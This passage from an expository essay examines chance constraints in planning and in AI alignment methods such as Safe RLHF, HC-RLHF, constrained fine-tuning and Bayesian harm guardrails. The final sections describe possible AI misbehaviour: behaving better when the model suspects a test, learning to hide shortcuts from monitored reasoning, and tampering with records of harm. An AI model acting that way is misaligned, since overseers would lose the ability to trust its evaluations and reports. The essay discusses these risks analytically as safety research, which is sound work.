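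CVaR limits are harder to work with than expected-cost limits. In *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues (2021) recover the linear program when they measure risk by expected cost. When they apply CVaR and similar measures step by step, the problem is generally not convex, and their method finds policies that may not be optimal. Learning also needs more data, because only runs that fall in the tail can be used to estimate how bad it is. Chow and colleagues used 500,000 sample runs for their small purchasing problem with a 5% tail. The designer must also specify how much worse a collision is than a scrape, whereas a chance constraint needs only a list of what counts as failure.

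### Putting a price on violations

A planner who can put a number on harm may not need a limit. Suppose that each unit of heating oil costs c to stock and each unit of unmet demand does harm worth p, with p greater than c. One more unit of stock costs c for certain and saves p if demand exceeds the stock. The company should therefore keep adding oil until

p × Pr(demand > stock) = c,

and the best plan runs short with probability c/p. A tolerance of 5% implies a shortage price of 20c, 1% implies 100c and 0.1% implies 1,000c. A manager who picks a tolerance has picked one of these prices, perhaps without knowing it.

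With p = 20c, the company in the earlier example holds 133 units under either method, but the methods differ when circumstances change. If the cost of stocking a unit doubles and the harm from a shortage stays the same, the best probability of a shortage rises to 10% and the stock falls to 126. A company that keeps its 5% tolerance still holds 133, as if each missing unit now did twice as much harm.

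Constrained reinforcement learning also implicitly weighs harm against reward. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, show that limits on expected cost are equivalent to a problem with penalties on the safety costs, provided that some policy meets every limit with room to spare. The penalty weights are the Lagrange multipliers. After training, a designer can look at a multiplier and ask whether avoiding one more unit of harm is worth that much reward.

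Andrew Hogan, James Morris and Howard Thompson criticized chance constraints on these grounds in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981). They compared the method with stochastic programming with recourse, which includes in the plan the cost of corrective action taken after the uncertain event, such as buying emergency oil. They argued that replacing recourse with chance constraints loses much of the practical usefulness. They also distinguished mathematical from economic equivalence, a distinction the doubled stocking cost illustrates, since two models can produce the same plan but differ in their economics. They found little evidence that people who applied chance constraints took the necessary care, and they called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

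Charnes and Cooper (1983), in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*, replied that the critics had based a general indictment on a "very simple artificial example" and had analyzed it wrongly. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984), in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, called this issue tangential and stood by their conclusions. Even if Charnes and Cooper were right about the example, that would not answer the complaint about careless applications. But planners can choose prices carelessly too, and some prices are very hard to choose. An oil company can find out what emergency supplies cost, but people disagree about what price to put on a pedestrian's life. A modest error in the price can also have a large effect, as Peng and colleagues found with their simulated car.

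### Blau's dilemma

A planner who can ignore a forecast should never be worse off for having one. In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974), R. A. Blau gave an example in which chance constraints appear to break this rule.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Demand is 100 units with probability 95% and 1,000 otherwise. Each unit costs 1, and the planner must meet demand with probability at least 95%. Without a forecast, a stock of 100 units is enough and costs 100.

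Suppose the planner now receives a perfect forecast, and the rule applies after it arrives. Stocking less than 1,000 is certain to fail when demand will be 1,000, so the planner must stock 1,000 in the severe case. The expected cost is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 145, which is 45 more than without the forecast. A forecast that detects only half of the severe cases raises the expected cost by less. When it gives no warning, the chance of a severe case is about 2.6%, which is within the tolerance, and the overall expected cost is 122.5. In Blau's example too, sample information has a negative value and perfect information has an even lower value.

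The planner could instead apply the rule to the total probability across all forecasts. The cheapest plan then supplies 100 in the ordinary case and nothing in the severe one. It meets demand 95% of the time at an expected cost of 95, so the forecast is worth 5. But the planner now supplies nothing even when a severe shortage is forecast, because any amount below 1,000 counts as a failure, which the tolerance already allows.

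Pricing expected harm removes both problems. If each missing unit does harm worth 10, the best plan without a forecast is to stock 100 units, for a total expected cost of 100 + 0.05 × 900 × 10 = 550. With a perfect forecast, the planner supplies everything needed at an expected cost of 145. The same extra 45 in spending now prevents 450 in expected harm. The plan with a forecast also never fails, but a chance-constrained model that minimizes only the cost of supply does not count this added reliability as a benefit.

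Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, complained that Blau had only sketched the wider philosophical objections. In the 1980s, R. Jagannathan restated the problem with a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, and found no anomaly in the value of information. I. H. LaValle objected in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* (1987) that the restated problem was not equivalent to the original, so it could not refute examples such as Blau's. Jagannathan, in *Response*, offered a counterexample to the result LaValle had relied on. *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, another note from that year, used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate that the value of information remains hard to explain within chance-constrained programming.

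The choice between the two versions of the rule also arises when a robot gets a better sensor. If the limit applies after every reading, the robot may face situations in which no action satisfies it. If the limit applies across all situations, the best policy may give up on safety in the situations the robot recognizes as dangerous.

### Randomized plans

A planner with a limit on its probability of failure can sometimes lower its expected cost by choosing at random. In an example from the 2016 study by Ono and colleagues, path A costs 20 and fails 0.5% of the time, while path B costs 10 and fails 1.5% of the time. If the limit is 1%, path A is acceptable on its own and path B is not. A planner that chooses between them with a fair coin has an expected cost of 15 and fails 1% of the time, which still meets the limit.

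Randomizing usually gains little. It reduced the cost on 37 of 200 randomly generated obstacle courses, often only marginally. On another course, with a tolerance of 2%, it shortened the expected path from 130.8 to 104.2.

Ono and colleagues also applied the idea to the Mars landing problem, with a tolerance of 0.1%. One landing plan fails 0.016% of the time and another 0.574%. Using the riskier plan with probability 15.1% brings the overall failure rate to 0.1% and shortens the rover's expected drive by about 0.7 metres. But if the riskier plan is drawn, someone who sees the result may consider the limit broken, because that plan's failure rate is nearly six times the tolerance. The mixture is easier to defend for a fleet of 1,000 landers, where mission planners would send 849 to the safer plan's site and 151 to the riskier plan's site.

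Mixing plans can also help under limits on expected cost. Ono and colleagues prove that a planner with K such limits never needs to mix more than K + 1 plans, but may need to mix that many to get the best result. If failures are priced instead, the planner doesn't need to mix. Suppose a failure costs P. Path A then has a total expected cost of 20 + 0.005P, and path B has 10 + 0.015P. Path B has the lower expected cost when P is below 1,000, and path A does when P is above 1,000. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an expected cost between the two, so it never beats the better path.

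## What chance constraints offer AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. A chance constraint is attractive here because it states the tolerated failure rate as a number, separately from the reward. A fixed penalty for harm does not specify that rate in advance. With a chance constraint, a developer could require a chatbot to give harmful answers to at most one prompt in 1,000 and train it to be as helpful as possible within that limit. Someone who thinks one in 1,000 is too many can object without knowing how the developer scores helpfulness.

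A chance constraint is incomplete until the developer specifies what the probability ranges over. This could be the prompts users send, the data the developer happened to collect, or the possible consequences of a single action. A guarantee about one of these may not cover the others.

### Limiting average harm

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. But a complete answer to a request for help with a crime is both helpful and harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harm judgments. The cost model is meant to give harmful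 answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the safety requirement as a limit on every answer the chatbot might give, with no tolerance for failure. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, explain that this problem is hard to solve with neural networks, because every possible answer has to meet the limit. Like many researchers after them, Dai and colleagues settled for a limit on the average:

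E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0.

C is the cost model's score for answer y to prompt x, the average covers both prompts and answers, and d is a safety margin. This is a one-step CMDP, and a Lagrange multiplier sets how heavily training penalizes harm.

Dai and colleagues describe d as a way to control the probability of a harmful answer, but a limit on the average score controls that probability only loosely. With d = 0, a chatbot that scores −1 on nine answers and +8 on the tenth meets the limit, although a tenth of its answers are harmful.

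The method still reduced harm. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, and from the second round they added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. The share of answers that human raters labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and raters also found the final model more helpful. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties, with weights from 0.01 to 100. With extreme weights, the model lost either helpfulness or safety, and moderate weights still worked less well than the adjustable multiplier. However, no one had set 2.45% as a tolerance before training.

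### Confidence that the average limit holds

A chatbot's average cost on a sample of prompts can be lower than its true average by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, present a method, HC-RLHF, that limits the probability of being misled in this way. The model it returns must satisfy

Pr(E[C(x, y)] ≤ L) ≥ 1 − ε,

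where L is the limit on average cost. The probability ranges over the draw of data. If many developers each collected their own prompts and ran the algorithm, at most a share ε of them would get a model whose true average cost exceeded L. All the users of an unlucky developer would then have an unsafe model. The users of a lucky one would have a model with an acceptable average, which could still give some very harmful answers.

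The algorithm splits the prompts into two parts and trains on the first under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

estimated average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ L.

The extra term is there because training evaluates many versions of the model on the same data, and some of them look safe by chance. K is larger when the developer wants more confidence and smaller when there are more data.

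The algorithm uses the second part of the data for a final safety test. It calculates an upper confidence limit on the finished model's average cost from the model's answers to these new prompts. Suppose the costs have a standard deviation of 5 and ε is 10%. The upper limit is then 0.10 above the measured average with 4,000 test prompts, and 0.65 above it with 100. If the upper limit exceeds L, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can keep the old model.

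In 30 trials with a small model and a tolerance of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. An algorithm with a true failure rate of 10% would get through 30 trials without a failure only about 4% of the time, so the result is good evidence that the rate is below 10%, but not that it is far below. Every model passed the final test, so the trials do not show how well the test catches unsafe ones.

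Chittepu and colleagues also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five cost limits. HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but each method had only one run per limit. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts and rated HC-RLHF's less harmful on 46 and Safe RLHF's less harmful on 29, with ties on the rest.

### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task, can undo the model's safety training even when the new data are harmless. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) addresses this problem by applying a chance constraint to individual examples.

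They begin with a set of prompts, each paired with a safe answer. For each pair, they measure

Δ = log π₀(y|x) − log π(y|x),

where π₀ is the reference model, from before fine-tuning, and π is the model now. A positive Δ means that the safe answer has become less likely. The chance constraint is

Pr(Δ ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − ε,

and its probability ranges over the safety examples. The main experiments use τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, so at most 5% of the safe answers may become more than about 10% less likely.

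**The upper bound.** A count of violations changes in jumps, so it gives training no useful gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with an upper bound of the kind that Nemirovski and Shapiro use, and require that

average of max(0, 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1)) ≤ 0.05.

At these settings the expression simplifies, because 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1) is just 10Δ. The constraint that training enforces is therefore

average of max(0, Δ) ≤ 0.005.

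This limit guarantees the chance constraint, because if more than 5% of examples had a Δ above 0.1, they alone would push the average over 0.005. But it limits average worsening, and the study argues against controlling averages. Unlike an ordinary average, this one counts improvements as zero, so gains on easy examples cannot make up for losses on hard ones.

**The corrected step.** Write f for the fine-tuning loss and g for the amount by which the bound exceeds its limit, so that a negative g means there is room to spare. Ordinary training moves the parameters in the direction −∇f. The method moves them in the direction

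−∇f − λ∇g, with λ = max(0, (κg − ∇g·∇f)/‖∇g‖²).

If the ordinary step is safe enough, λ is zero and the step is unchanged. Otherwise the method makes the smallest correction that keeps g from rising too fast. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to one divided by the learning rate. To a first approximation, a plain gradient step can then raise g to its limit but not past it. If g is already above the limit, the step is meant to bring it back at once.

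This works exactly only if g and its gradient are exact. In practice, the method estimates them at each step from ten safety examples, so one bad example makes up 10% of the sample, twice the tolerance. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that noise in these estimates can cause violations and suggest a buffer.

Their experiments used three open models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. They first trained each model on 5,000 safe answers to produce the reference model. They then fine-tuned it on examples, half of them harmful and half teaching one of three tasks: judging whether a text is positive or negative (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) or solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They then gave each model 700 harmful prompts and used a classifier to flag harmful answers. The results for SST-2 and GSM8K, averaged over three runs, are as follows.

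| Model and task | Harmful answers: reference model | Harmful answers: no defense | Harmful answers: constrained | Task accuracy: no defense | Task accuracy: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, SST-2 | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, GSM8K | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, SST-2 | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, GSM8K | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
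| Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

The constrained models stayed close to their reference models throughout, including on AG News. This reduced accuracy only slightly on SST-2, but the smaller Qwen model learned much less mathematics than it did without a defense. None of the seven rival defenses gave that model both good accuracy in mathematics and few harmful answers. SafeGrad reached 54.2% accuracy with 49.5% of answers harmful, while SafeLoRA and AsFT kept harm near the reference level but scored below 14% in accuracy. On the larger Qwen model, SafeLoRA gave fewer harmful answers than the chance-constrained method on all three tasks, and AsFT did so on two.

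Training Llama on safe answers had raised its share of harmful answers from 55.3% to 78.6%, and the constraint then preserved the higher figure. The constraint limits how many examples get worse relative to the reference model, so a 5% tolerance is compatible with any rate of harmful answers.

The constraint did not always preserve good behavior. When Entesari and Fazlyab started from a safer version of the smaller Qwen model, the share of harmful answers rose from 20.4% to between 34.7% and 37.8% after constrained fine-tuning. They suggest that the likelihood of a fixed set of safe answers does not fully measure the model's safety, and that the settings, which they had not retuned for this model, may have been too loose.

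No experiment compares the chance constraint with an ordinary average limit under the same training method. The closest test keeps the constraint but replaces the corrected step with a conventional Lagrange multiplier. This raised harmful answers from 30.3% to 38.0% on GSM8K and made little difference on the other tasks. On SST-2, harmful answers stayed between 30.0% and 32.0% as the tolerance varied from 1% to 20%. The study is good evidence that the whole method can limit the damage from harmful fine-tuning data, but it is not evidence that limiting the frequency of failures works better than limiting their average, or that a developer can use the tolerance to set the rate of harmful answers.

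### Blocking actions that may cause harm

A developer can also check each action before the system carries it out. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. This probability covers the possible outcomes of one action in one situation.

The probability that an action causes harm depends on which theory of the world is correct. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% given the data so far, and predict harm with probabilities of 0.1%, 2% and 40%. The weighted average is 2.6%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the action, even though the risk is 40% if the third theory is true.

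Bengio and colleagues therefore use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction a of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. In the example, the guardrail drops the third theory and allows the action when a = 0.1, but keeps that theory and blocks the action when a = 0.01.

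They prove that if a is less than β times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − β the guardrail never drops the true theory. As long as the guardrail keeps that theory, its estimate of harm is never too low. But a can have to be very small. With 1,024 theories equally likely at the start and β = 5%, a must be below about 0.00005, so the guardrail has to account for very unlikely theories.

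Bengio and colleagues tested this in a game with 1,024 possible theories. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. When *a* was near zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When *a* was near one, the agent died often. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the theories.

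*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a broader family of such proposals. Each has a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The resulting guarantee may be an upper bound on the probability of violating the specification.

One objection is that nobody has a complete model of the world or a precise definition of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that the model needs only as much detail as the specification and setting require, and should overestimate the possible effects where feasible. Bengio and colleagues propose treating the specification's meaning as uncertain too, so that the guardrail accounts for several interpretations. These answers make the task smaller, but any guarantee still depends on the model including the ways harm could actually happen.

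Bengio and colleagues also point out that the guardrail can be overcautious, and suggest that the agent could learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior. The probabilities may also take too long to calculate, so they suggest training a neural network to estimate them. But the network will make mistakes, and they leave open how to stop the agent from learning to exploit those mistakes.

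### Many actions and rare failures

A limit on each action can still permit a high overall risk. In the game, even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many deaths when its threshold was 10%, since 25 actions at that level of risk give a 93% chance of an explosion. Much smaller risks add up as well. If each action has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 actions is

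1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 = 63%.

To keep the risk over all 10,000 actions below 1%, the developer needs a limit of about one in a million per action. By Boole's inequality, this limit is enough even if the failures are not independent.

Showing that a system meets such a limit takes a great deal of testing. If the true failure rate were one in a million, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be (1 − 0.000001)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about three million. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million therefore needs about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

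### Attackers, tests and proxies

These calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. Attackers can break this assumption because they choose their inputs to cause failures. If a chatbot fails on one prompt in a million, ordinary users will rarely see it fail, but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it repeatedly. Charnes and Cooper's team rejected a hostile opponent as a model of winter weather, but it is a reasonable model of someone trying to get dangerous instructions from a chatbot.

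The prompts a model receives in ordinary use can also change. Chittepu and colleagues note that their guarantee assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and in use. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about a method that uses a small sample of prompts to set the penalty for harm, then applies that penalty when the trained model answers.

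The model may also recognize that it is being tested. Language models sometimes remark, while answering, that they might be under evaluation, though this does not prove that they behave differently as a result. If a model does behave better when it suspects a test, its failure rate in use could be much higher than even three million trials without a failure would suggest.

Finally, a constraint can limit only detected violations. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted more to alarming words than to meaning. For example, it gave an unsafe score to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and told the user not to attempt it. Training a chatbot against that score rewards it for avoiding certain words, whether or not its answers become safer.

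Training against a flawed measure can also teach a model to hide the behavior that the training was meant to prevent. If developers penalize a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model can learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them. A chance constraint on detected shortcuts could create the same incentive.

Bengio and colleagues consider a related problem, in which an agent tampers with the records of harm. Before any tampering occurs, the data cannot distinguish a theory that predicts harm from one that predicts recorded harm. A sufficiently cautious guardrail would keep both theories and could block the first attempt, if the true theory counts tampering as harm.
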